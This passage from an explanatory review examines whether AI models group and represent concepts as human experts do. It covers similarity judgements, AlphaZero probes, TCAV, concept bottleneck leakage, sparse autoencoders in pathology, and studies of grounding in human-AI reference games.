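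2. They used the teacher to sort a much larger collection of photographs into clusters, drew triplets from these and recorded how likely the teacher was to choose each picture.
3. They trained other models, the "students", to give the same probabilities.

They then tested the students on new human judgements about three kinds of triplet: three broadly different things, three things from one category, and two things from one category with one from another.

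| Triplets | Students before training | Students after training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| One category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two of a kind and an outsider | about 70% to over 90% | up to 93% | 89% |

The students could score above the level of agreement among people because the researchers scored them against the most common answer, and individual people often chose a different one. The students improved most on triplets of broadly different things. Before the training, one model placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals. The students' uncertainty about broad triplets also came to correlate with how long people took to decide, at about 0.5, compared with almost zero before the training.

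Learning from people's similarity judgements also helped the models with other tasks. In 32 of 40 comparisons, they became better at classifying images after a single labelled example of each class. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can converse about pictures. These matched or slightly beat the better vision models before training, but did much worse than the trained student models. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) addresses the same problem for models that handle both text and images, starting from the dimensions that other researchers had derived from the THINGS choices.

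*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports that different networks' similarities between items typically correlated with each other at only 0.2 to 0.5 before the networks were fitted to people's choices in the THINGS dataset. Fitting made the networks much more alike, so a good fit afterwards is poor evidence that the original network grouped things as people do.

It also matters whose judgements researchers collect. Most of the general public would presumably sort physics problems by whether they involve planes or springs, and a model trained on the majority's answers would learn to sort like a novice.

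### Are all good models becoming alike?

If all capable models grouped things the same way, experts would have only one way of grouping things to learn. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that models are converging on a single representation, even when some learn from text and others from pictures. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of the real world. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models learn the statistics of the world behind them.

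Huh and colleagues measure how similar two models are by comparing which items each model places close together. For a given photograph, they find the photographs that a vision model places closest to it, then find the captions that a language model places closest to its caption. The score is the share of neighbours that appear in both lists, averaged over all items. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Language models that were better at predicting text also matched vision models more closely, although many of the models had learned from only words or only pictures.

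They suggest three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument, which starts from how often two events *a* and *b* occur together:

*K*(*a*,*b*) = log [P(*a*,*b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))]

If dogs appear in 10% of scenes and leads in 10%, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they appear together in 5%, five times as often, *K* is the logarithm of 5. Huh and colleagues show that some common training methods lead a model to use *K* as its measure of similarity. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, any two pictures occur together as often as their descriptions do, so a model trained on either will arrive at the same similarities.

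Real captions leave things out, so this condition never quite holds. Huh and colleagues ask how language could convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". In line with their argument, agreement between language and vision models increased when captions were more detailed. But the agreement was modest. The highest score in their main comparison of language and vision was 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether that is strong or weak.

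Part of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that many similarity scores rise when models use longer lists of numbers, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons and two with 80 layers each give 6,400, so the larger models will have a higher best score by luck alone.

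To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one model, so that the photograph of a dog might be paired with the caption of a bridge. Any similarity that remains after shuffling is due to chance, so they counted only the similarity above that level. Most of the convergence then disappeared on measures that compare all similarities at once, but the agreement about neighbours remained. Chance has little effect on that measure, since the lists of ten neighbours out of 1,000 items from two unrelated models would overlap by only 1% on average. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on how close they are.

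Other papers question what the models are supposed to be converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on this, and reports that similarity is linked to performance only under the neighbour measure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different embeddings share a structure of meaning but rejects the appeal to Plato. It argues that representations can't converge on the probabilities of events in the world, because those probabilities are not themselves a representation.

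Agreement between models also does not imply agreement with people. The networks that Mahner and colleagues tested all relied more on appearance than people do, and networks could become more alike in this respect without becoming more like people.

### The right pairs for the wrong reason

Suppose a model pairs problem A with problem C, and B with D, as the experts do, so its correlation with them is 1. The model may still be grouping the problems by the quantity to be found, if that is a speed in A and C and a force in B and D. A fifth problem, in which a speed has to be found using Newton's second law, would expose the difference. The model would put it with A and C, while the experts would put it with B and D, which are solved with the same law.

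Quine's linguist had the same difficulty with "Gavagai", and philosophers of mind call a version of it the disjunction problem. If something in an animal's head responds to horses, and also to cows on dark nights, it is unclear whether it stands for horses or for "horses or cows on dark nights". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on correlation can't answer such questions about neural networks, and that researchers should look at what a representation does in a task. For the physics problems, that would mean asking the model to solve them and checking whether it uses the principle it supposedly used to sort them.

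Similarity also depends on the purpose. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that things can be alike in many ways, and the psychologist Amos Tversky's evidence that people's judgements depend on context and even on the order of comparison. In Tversky's best-known example, people find North Korea more like China than China like North Korea. A single similarity score for each pair can't represent this asymmetry. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that such scores can still predict people's judgements well if the weight of each dimension is adjusted for each context. A radiologist may well need this flexibility, because two patches that look alike when she writes a description may look quite different when she decides on a biopsy.

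### What about experts?

The human judgements in these studies came from members of the public and volunteers in psychology experiments, so their agreement with models is weak evidence that a model groups chest scans like a radiologist or physics problems like a physicist. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) uses experts, but they score proposals rather than group them. Because a score shows what an expert decided but not why, the experts also describe their criteria and explain their scores for a few examples. Such explanations would also be useful in a sorting study, though experts may not be able to say how they decide which items belong together.

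The odd-one-out task would work well with experts. In the four-problem example, experts and novices would choose differently from any three of the problems. Given A, B and C, an expert leaves out B and a novice leaves out C. A tester could start from the 20 problems in which Chi and colleagues varied the objects and the principles separately, but should write new ones because a language model may have read about that study.

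She would also need a noise ceiling for the experts, which is a measure of how well they agree with each other. The experienced readers of mammograms in Berg's study often disagreed about the shape of a mass. If a model agreed with one of them no better than they agreed with each other, the model might be sorting masses badly, or the readers might just sort them differently. To tell which, she would first have to give several experts the same triplets and compare their answers.

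## Can experts' concepts be found in a model, or built into it?

A model can group physics problems as experts do while relying on something else, such as whether a problem asks for a speed or a force. Researchers can also look for the experts' concept in a neural network's activations, usually with a probe, a small model that learns to read one chosen concept from those activations.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used probes on AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess program that plays better than any person. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so any human concepts in its activations can't have come from human games.

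### What can a probe read?

AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and estimates how the game will end and which moves are promising. It does this through 20 layers with 16,384 activations each. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any rule that gives each position a number. "Bishop pair", for example, is 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. They borrowed many concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written rules for things like king safety, and wrote 116 more.

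To test one concept at one layer, they did the following:

1. They took positions from 100,000 recorded human games, worked out the concept's value for each position and recorded the layer's activations.
2. They fitted a probe, *g*(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *b*, to a large sample of these positions. Here *z* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. To get *w* · *z*, the computer multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. For yes-or-no concepts, it then turns *g* into a probability.
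3. They compared the probe's estimates with the true values on positions it had not seen.

For concepts with a range of values, the score is

*r*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average value)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute a concept from the positions of the pieces, and its success would not be evidence that AlphaZero had learned it. McGrath and colleagues also penalised large weights, which forced the probe to rely on a small part of the activations. They repeated the test on every layer of many versions of the network, saved during a million training steps.

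| Concept | Where and when a probe could read it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall score for the position | Hardly at all before 16,000 steps; above 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 steps on |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate | Better and better through the layers |
| Threats in general; imbalance in pieces | Best at an early layer of the trained network, then much worse |
| Number of pawns on the bishop's colour | Poorly, even at the best layer |

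Some concepts take several layers to compute because each layer combines information only from nearby squares, and a bishop can attack from across the board. The concepts that fade in later layers may be intermediate results that the network uses and then drops, or the network may keep them in a form that such a simple probe can't read. A researcher who looked only at the last layer would miss them.

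McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In 12 of them the estimate was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rule can ignore the possible capture, because another part of the program plays out the exchange before scoring the position. AlphaZero's network has to allow for it. The two programs' concepts of a good position are therefore similar, but they differ in the middle of an exchange.

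Many concepts became readable at around 32,000 training steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, looked at games between saved versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps had a solid grasp of piece values, which the version at 16,000 lacked, and that the version at 64,000 was better at judging king safety. McGrath and colleagues found much the same order when they tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluations from Stockfish's concepts. Piece values began to matter at 16,000 steps, and king safety and mobility at 32,000 or later.

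### Why might a readable concept do nothing?

A probe can count the pieces from the raw board, before the network has computed anything. Every fact about a chess position follows from the board, so a layer can't add information and can only make some of it easier to extract. A high probe score therefore means that a concept is available in a simple form, but later layers may not use it. Similarly, a colleague can read a patient's age at the top of a radiologist's report even if the age played no part in the diagnosis.

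The probe may also have detected something that merely accompanies the concept, which is Quine's problem again. Testing the probe on new positions does not help tell them apart if the two occur together in nearly all human games.

A better test is to change the concept and see whether the model's answer changes, but this is hard to do cleanly. Suppose a queen stands between its own king and an attacking rook. Moving the queen out of danger also puts the king in check, so the test changes two concepts at once. A tester could instead alter the network's activations directly, but this might produce a combination that no real position causes, and the network's answer may then be meaningless. McGrath and colleagues did not run such a test, and they say that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

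### Testing with concept vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measure something closer to use. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors or TCAV, estimates whether a model's answer would change if its activations moved slightly towards a concept. It works on a finished model, and the user needs only some examples of the concept. To find out whether stripes matter when a model recognises zebras, a researcher would take these steps:

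1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Put both sets through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. It finds a flat boundary with the striped pictures mostly on one side.
4. Take the vector that points straight out from the boundary towards the striped side, which mathematicians call its normal. Scaled to length 1, this is the concept vector, *v*.
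5. For each zebra picture, calculate whether the model's score for "zebra" rises or falls as the activations move along *v*.
6. Count the share of zebra pictures for which it rises.

The fifth step uses a directional derivative:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of activations for picture *x*, and *h* is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for "zebra". The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast that score changes with each activation. The result of the sixth step is

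TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

Suppose the layer has only two activations and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one picture is (2, −1), then *S* is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the model's output for "zebra". If the gradient for another picture is (1, −1), *S* is −0.2 and the step lowers that output. If *S* is positive for 80 out of 100 pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8.

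Even a random set of pictures gives some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. A concept's score also ignores the size of each effect, so a concept that raises the zebra score slightly in every picture gets a higher score (1) than one that raises it a lot in half of them (0.5).

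Kim and colleagues checked the method against a separate test of what networks had learned to rely on. They trained several networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network could do well only if it had learned from the pictures themselves. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people also judged some of the same networks from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect an answer. They correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

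### A doctor disagrees

The medical test used a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (none) to 4 (the most severe). Doctors grade the disease by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment, and Kim and colleagues made a concept vector for each sign.

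For grade 4, the signs that doctors use for diagnosis had high TCAV scores, and a sign that they don't use had a low one. For grade 1, microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did another category of aneurysms that is more typical of grade 2. The model also often graded mild (grade 1) cases as 2, as one would expect if it connected those aneurysms with mild disease. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

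TCAV gave the doctor no way to reduce the influence of those aneurysms, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether doing so would correct the grades. They also consulted only one doctor. But with TCAV she could see which sign she and the model treated differently, something she could not have learned from a list of wrong grades.

### Pathologists at the sliders

Concept vectors can also let an expert give a machine instructions. Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, sometimes look for similar images from past patients when they are unsure about a case. A search program can find images with similar embeddings, but whether a pathologist wants it to consider a feature such as inflammation may change from one search to the next.

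Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, built a search program with a slider for each of several concepts. One was "fused glands", which helps to separate grade 3 from grade 4 in prostate cancer. Two pathologists marked which concepts were present in 100 images, and a linear classifier turned their marks into concept vectors, as in TCAV. About 20 examples per concept were nearly as good as all of them. If *q* is the embedding of the patient's image, moving the slider halfway gives

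*q*′ = *q* + 0.5 × *v*

and the program shows the past images closest to *q*′.

To check the vectors, pathologists rated how much of a concept the search results contained, without knowing which results came from a moved slider. The average rating rose from 2.6 to 5.4 on a scale of 1 to 7. Another pathologist, shown only the images, guessed most of the concepts correctly. For fused glands, though, this pathologist also named three other things, two of which tend to occur with fused glands in real tissue.

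The sliders did not always work in reverse. When pathologists asked for less of "fused glands", they expected separate glands but sometimes got tissue with no glands. The first classifier had learned to distinguish fused glands from everything else, whereas pathologists think of them as the opposite of separate glands. Cai and colleagues corrected this by using examples of the opposite concept as the negative examples. A concept vector therefore depends as much on what experts contrast the concept with as on their examples of it.

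Twelve pathologists then diagnosed six prostate images on which earlier pathologists had disagreed. They used the new program, which also let them search by part of an image or by marking good results, for three of the images, and an ordinary search that only listed similar images for the other three.

| Average rating, out of 7 | New program | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 4.7 | 3.7 |
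| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| The program is capable | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| The program is benevolent (has the user's interests at heart) | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Would use it in their own practice | 5.6 | 2.7 |

The pathologists also used the two searches differently. With the ordinary search, they paged through the results, "just kind of flipping through the book," as one put it. With the sliders, some laid out a range from separate to fused glands, along with the earlier diagnoses, and judged where their own case fell. When a result surprised them, they changed the search to find out whether the program had made a mistake or they had missed something.

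However, their diagnoses were no more accurate. The study was too small to detect a modest difference in either direction, and the pathologists had three new tools at once, so the sliders may not have caused the better ratings. Trust went up without any sign that accuracy did, which could be a problem because a pathologist who expects grade 4 can push the slider towards fused glands and find plenty of grade 4 cases. One participant worried about "injecting too much of my interpretation into it".

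### Building the concepts in

Developers can also give a model the experts' concepts from the start. In a language model they can train a new word to stand for a concept. For images, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea, in which a model first predicts concepts that experts have defined and then computes its answer only from those. If *x* is the image, *g* the part that predicts the concepts and *f* the part that gives the answer, then

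answer = *f*(*g*(*x*))

An expert can read the values of *g*(*x*), change one that looks wrong and see what *f* now makes of it.

Koh and colleagues tried this on 36,369 knee X-rays from people with osteoarthritis or at risk of it. The model first predicted ten features that radiologists had rated, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and then used them to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. The best versions were about as accurate as an ordinary model, with a typical error of 0.42 of a grade compared with 0.44. Building the concepts in also worked better than looking for them afterwards. The bottleneck's values had an average correlation of 0.84 with the radiologists' ratings, compared with 0.72 for probes on the ordinary model.

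Koh and colleagues then replaced some of the model's concept values with the radiologists' ratings. Correcting two of the ten values reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

This is the most a radiologist could hope to gain from two corrections, because the corrections came from ratings already on file, not from a doctor using the system, and the experiment treated them as always right. A doctor in a hurry would sometimes make a good value worse. Radiologists also use these features to decide the grade, so correcting them was bound to help. With a disease that doctors understand less well, the right ten features would be harder to choose.

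On photographs of birds, the best bottleneck model, which predicted 112 features such as wing colour, named the wrong species in 20% of cases, compared with about 17% for an ordinary model. Koh and colleagues then trained new models on pictures in which every species had its own kind of background, such as a forest or a coffee shop, and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. Here the bottleneck models did better, getting about 48–50% wrong compared with 63% for the ordinary model, probably because a feature such as a black wing looks much the same against any background.

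### What leaks through

In one of Koh and colleagues' versions, correcting the concepts made the answers slightly worse. They had trained both parts of the model together, to keep this total small:

error in the answer + λ × errors in the concepts

With λ (lambda) at 0.01, training rewarded good answers far more than accurate concepts, so the values in the bottleneck no longer matched their labeled concepts exactly.

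This can happen because a bottleneck usually passes on a score, such as 0.9, rather than a yes or no. Suppose a model learns to give bone spurs 0.8 in a mildly damaged knee and 0.95 in a badly damaged one. Both scores mean "bone spur", so the concept looks accurate, but *f* can use the difference to predict the grade. Researchers call this leakage. A radiologist who confirms the spur by setting the score to 1 erases this extra information without knowing it was there.

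*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) argues that leakage can occur even if developers train the model on the concepts before giving it a task. Each concept's score still reflects how far a case lies from the border between yes and no, and several of these distances together can locate the case well enough to predict something else. The paper also finds that leakage is not completely stopped by adding spare unlabelled values or by making the concepts less correlated.

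In some tests in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), the concepts were designed to have no connection with the answer, so a model that used only them should have been right about half the time. The model did much better when the bottleneck contained scores, but its accuracy fell back to about half when the researchers rounded every score to yes or no. Rounding may not always be enough, because *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that yes-or-no concepts can also leak information, though less than scores do.

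A developer can easily miss a leak because the model's answers don't get worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) adds that even concepts which a model predicts accurately can leak. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) therefore looks for answers that are too good:

leakage = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

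If perfect knowledge of the ten features would allow 80% accuracy and the model reaches 86%, the other six points must come from information beyond those features. This comparison can miss leakage in a model that scores below 80% for other reasons. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures the extra information in the concepts directly, with one score for extra information about the answer and another for extra information about the other concepts.

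*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes removing the extra information during training, with the same information bottleneck that Zaslavsky and colleagues applied to colour words. Each value in the model should then depend only on its own concept, so a doctor could change that value without changing anything else.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is harmless, and that a model needs it when the experts' list of concepts is incomplete. Ten features may well miss something that matters in a knee, and a model without leakage has to ignore whatever they miss. This is a fair defence of the model's accuracy, but a radiologist who reads "bone spur, 0.95" still misunderstands why the grade is high, and her corrections may still backfire. Koh and colleagues considered a separate channel for whatever the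 concepts leave out, but that channel may also carry information about bone spurs, which would remain after she corrected the score.

### Naming what an autoencoder finds

Probes, concept vectors and bottlenecks all start with concepts that experts supply. A sparse autoencoder starts without any. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of features, using only a few at a time:

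*z* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction in the activations that represents a feature, and each *a* measures how strongly that feature is present. Nearly all the *a*s are zero for any one input. Researchers hope that features used so sparingly will each stand for something a person could recognise, but someone still has to find out what each one stands for.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used a language model to describe the features. Just ten features preserved up to 88% of the original performance on medical tasks, but a language model's description of a feature is only a guess until an expert checks it. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) checked automatic explanations of tissue classifiers against descriptions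 that pathologists had prepared for seven tasks. One common type of explanation, which attributes a classifier's output to many concepts at once, did no better than chance. Explanations limited to a few concepts recovered much of what the pathologists knew.

Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, used pathologists' judgements to name features. Their autoencoder turned the activations for each small square of prostate tissue into 2,048 features, about 48 of them active at a time. Three pathologists had each outlined growth patterns, such as cribriform glands, which have sieve-like holes, on 812 tissue samples. A program learned which features predicted how many of the three had outlined a pattern at a given spot. This gave 69 features names from six patterns.

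No pathologist examined the features to identify them. The program also adjusted the autoencoder while matching features to outlines, so the 69 features are partly discoveries and partly pathologists' concepts that were built in. Zafeiriou and colleagues mention that Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine sparse features with experts' interpretations of them.

The named features also worked well on biopsies from another hospital. A spot with cribriform glands scored higher on the cribriform features than a spot without them about 85% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Zafeiriou and colleagues also ran the kind of test that McGrath and colleagues had only discussed. They set the named features for a cancer grade to zero and had a second network grade the tissue from what was left. Its predictions of that grade fell by 49% to 98%, depending on the grade, and by less when they instead removed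 randomly chosen features that were equally active. The grading network therefore uses the named features, though removing several at once may also create activations that no real tissue would produce.

Some concepts share features. For example, the features for dead tissue inside a tumour are mostly the same as those for cancer cells growing in cords, because the two often occur together in the pathologists' outlines. There is also no single correct set of features to find. Zafeiriou and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who trained autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points and got different features.

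The grading network also takes the other 1,979 features as input, though they have no names. Some may be combinations of little interest, and others may correspond to things that pathologists see but did not outline. A few could be useful and new to pathologists. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) explored this possibility in chess by looking for concepts in AlphaZero that grandmasters did not yet have.

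## Do language models build common ground in conversation?

Few people who work with a language model see its activations, so a radiologist who wants to know whether a chatbot has understood her has to find out by talking to it. If the chatbot builds common ground as people do, it should ask when something is unclear, and the two should need fewer words as the conversation goes on. Researchers have looked for clarifying questions in records of conversations, and for shorter exchanges in reference games with an AI partner.

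### How often do models ask?

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared three collections of English conversations. In WildChat and Bing Chat, people talked to OpenAI's models, while in MultiWOZ another person played the assistant. A language model labelled each message by its role in grounding, such as asking for clarification or repairing a misunderstanding (for example, the user meant JavaScript, not Python). On a small sample, these labels agreed fairly well with the researchers' own.

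| Share of messages | AI assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users repair a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| Users rephrase a request | 5% | 4% |
| Users ask for clarification | 6% | 3% |
| Assistants ask for clarification | 2% | 2% |
| Assistants answer far more than the user asked | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that models are three times less likely than people to ask for clarification. But that figure compares AI assistants with their users, and people who played the assistant asked just as rarely as the models did. Repairs are better evidence of a difference between models and people, because users had to correct an AI assistant six times as often as a human one. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions, which ask for more information, as AI assistants did, but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants. The tasks were not the same in all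 three collections, though, which may explain some of these differences.

Misunderstandings also tended to come in runs. In WildChat, users began by dealing with a misunderstanding 12% of the time. If a user had just dealt with one, the chance that their next message would also do so was 30%. In about one session in ten, the user repeated or corrected a request they had made in another session less than half an hour earlier. The first misunderstanding may not have caused the later ones, since a difficult request could cause them all.

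An earlier study, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), compares people and models at the same point in the same conversation. It uses 300 conversations from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. Each time the supporter, teacher or fundraiser was about to speak, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write its own version of the next message. Its messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgment. In one lesson, a student said that they were the leader of their class, like a president or mayor, and the teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead replied that being the leader of a class was a big responsibility.

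They then told GPT-3.5 to ask more questions. In the emotional support conversations, the share of its messages with a follow-up question rose from 11% to 42%, compared with 28% for the human supporters. But its agreement with the supporters on where to ask, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose only from 0.12 to 0.26. For clarifying questions, agreement was no better than chance. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but much newer ones also ask questions at the wrong moment in experiments.

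### Twelve baskets

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), players matched photographs of 12 baskets. The baskets have no obvious names, and several look alike. LVLMs are large vision-language models, which take images as well as text. One of the researchers is Susan Brennan, Clark's co-author on grounding and conceptual pacts, and the game closely follows Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's. The baskets replace the tangrams, the matcher's set includes a few extras, and the partners type as much as they like instead of talking.

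Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets in a new order, and kept the same roles throughout. Both partners were people in 32 pairs, a person directed a GPT-5.2 matcher in 22, GPT-5.2 directed a human matcher in 17, and both partners were GPT-5.2 in 18. Zeng and colleagues recruited the people online, and these participants knew that their partner might be an AI but not whether it was.

Zeng and colleagues used five main measures:

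- **Accuracy** is the share of the 12 baskets that the matcher placed correctly.
- **Words** are all the words the two partners typed in a round.
- **Turns** count how often the conversation passed between them. Everything one partner types before the other replies is one turn.
- **Description length** is the number of content words (leaving out words like "the" and "with") that the director uses to describe the baskets.
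- **Lexical overlap** is the share of content words in a description that the director had also used for that basket in the previous round.

If a director says "wicker basket, tall handle" in one round and "tall handle" in the next, the overlap is 2/2, or 1, the same as if the director had repeated all four words. A high overlap therefore suggests a pact only if the description also gets shorter.

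| Director and matcher | Accuracy over four rounds | Words per round | Lexical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 80% to over 90% | Few, and falling by about 75 a round | Over 50% |
| Two AIs | 92% to 77% | About 1,400 throughout | About 60% |
| Person directs AI | Lowest at the start, no clear change | The most of all | Low |
| AI directs person | 85%, then falling by about 15 points a round | At first twice as many as two people, with no clear drop | Falling |

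The human pairs behaved like Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's students. One pair called a basket the "scary rodent" by the third round, using a word the matcher had suggested. Another pair called a basket "the one we worked hard on last time", which would mean nothing to anyone else.

The AI pairs described the baskets at length in every round, using about 37 content words per basket in both the first and the fourth. An AI matcher would often repeat the whole description back, confirming for example that it had placed "the tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket with two small loop handles", whereas a human matcher typed "got it".

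Some people who directed an AI matcher did try to settle on a name. In one conversation about a rabbit-shaped basket, the matcher asked whether the rabbit had little feet. The director started using the word "feet", and by the fourth round was calling the basket "the front facing rabbit with feet". The AI matcher answered with a description that mentioned the rabbit's red eyes again.

The matchers kept requesting confirmation partly because Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5.2 fill in a form on every turn, which included writing a question that would tell two baskets apart or confirm a feature. When they tried a simpler prompt without the advice on how to communicate, an AI pair still used about 1,000 words a round, so the prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior.

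Accuracy fell steeply with an AI director and a human matcher partly because the AI sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order after the first round, a problem separate from the lack of pacts. One matcher worked through two rounds of questions about the band on a bucket-shaped basket and placed it correctly both times. In the third round, the AI described a basket shaped like a cat's head instead of the bucket. Common ground about the bucket would not have helped the matcher, who had no way of knowing that this was the wrong basket. Zeng and colleagues think that the changing descriptions also contributed, but they had not yet counted how many mistakes came from each cause.

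Afterwards, people rated how capable their partner was on a scale from 1 to 5. Human partners averaged between 4.7 and 4.8, and AI partners between 2.6 and 2.8.

### The same idea with tangrams

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for AI pairs. The players described and identified ten tangrams that look vaguely like people. On each turn, the director saw one marked figure and sent a single description. The matcher chose a figure, then both players saw the intended figure and the matcher's choice, and swapped roles. They played 50 turns in five blocks, with every figure coming up once per block. The AI was GPT-5, set to do a little reasoning before answering, and the 109 people were undergraduates.

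| | Two people | Two AIs | Person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first block to last | 81% to 93% | 56% to 99% | 54% to about 70% |
| Words per description | 20 to 6 | 58 to 56 | About 30 by the end |
| Lexical overlap | 0.23 to 0.43 | About twice the human figure by the end | About 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Descriptions based on an analogy | 68% | 5% | 24% |

A matcher who guessed at random would be right 10% of the time, so even the mixed pairs understood each other to some extent. They improved about as steadily as the human pairs, but started so far behind that they never caught up. The AI pairs reached 99% by the fourth block, without making their descriptions noticeably shorter.

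Jones and colleagues measured lexical overlap differently, dividing the number of words two descriptions share by the total number of different words in the two. If "wicker basket, tall handle" is followed by "tall handle", the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. A director who repeats all four words scores 1. Shortening a description therefore lowers the score, so this measure exaggerates the AI pairs' lead. This effect doesn't explain why the mixed pairs lagged, because their descriptions, like the AI pairs', changed length much less than the human pairs' did.

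People mostly said what a figure looked like, such as an ice skater. GPT-5 mostly described triangles and where they pointed, sometimes adding an analogy. If this difference in style was the problem, a prompt might solve it. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, to be very brief and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. For example, it might at first call a figure a "leaping dancer" and list its limbs, but later could say just "leaping dancer".

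The prompt made the descriptions about as long as those in human pairs, and more than half used an analogy. People liked this partner better, and 59% took it for a person, compared with 12% for the ordinary version. But accuracy and lexical overlap in mixed pairs rose only slightly and stayed far below those of human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt did very well and kept using the same short names. Jones and colleagues had adjusted the prompt on games between AIs until the descriptions looked right, so these games are not a fair test of how well it works, but they do show that GPT-5 can shorten a description and keep using it.

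### Why do the two experiments disagree?

In both experiments, AI pairs talked at length, reused much of their wording and, without special instructions, didn't get any briefer. The accuracy results differ, but the two games also differ in nearly everything that might affect accuracy.

| | Baskets | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.2, reasoning switched off | GPT-5, low reasoning |
| Task | Place 12 baskets in order | Pick one marked figure out of ten |
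| Roles | Fixed | Swapped every turn |
| Conversation | As many messages as they like | One description, then a choice |
| Feedback | After a whole round | After every choice |
| Times each item came up | 4 | 5 |
| AI pairs' accuracy | 92% to 77% | 56% to 99% |

Of these differences, researchers have varied only the model and its reasoning, and only on a small scale. Zeng and colleagues turned on GPT-5.2's reasoning and ran one or two games at each level of effort.

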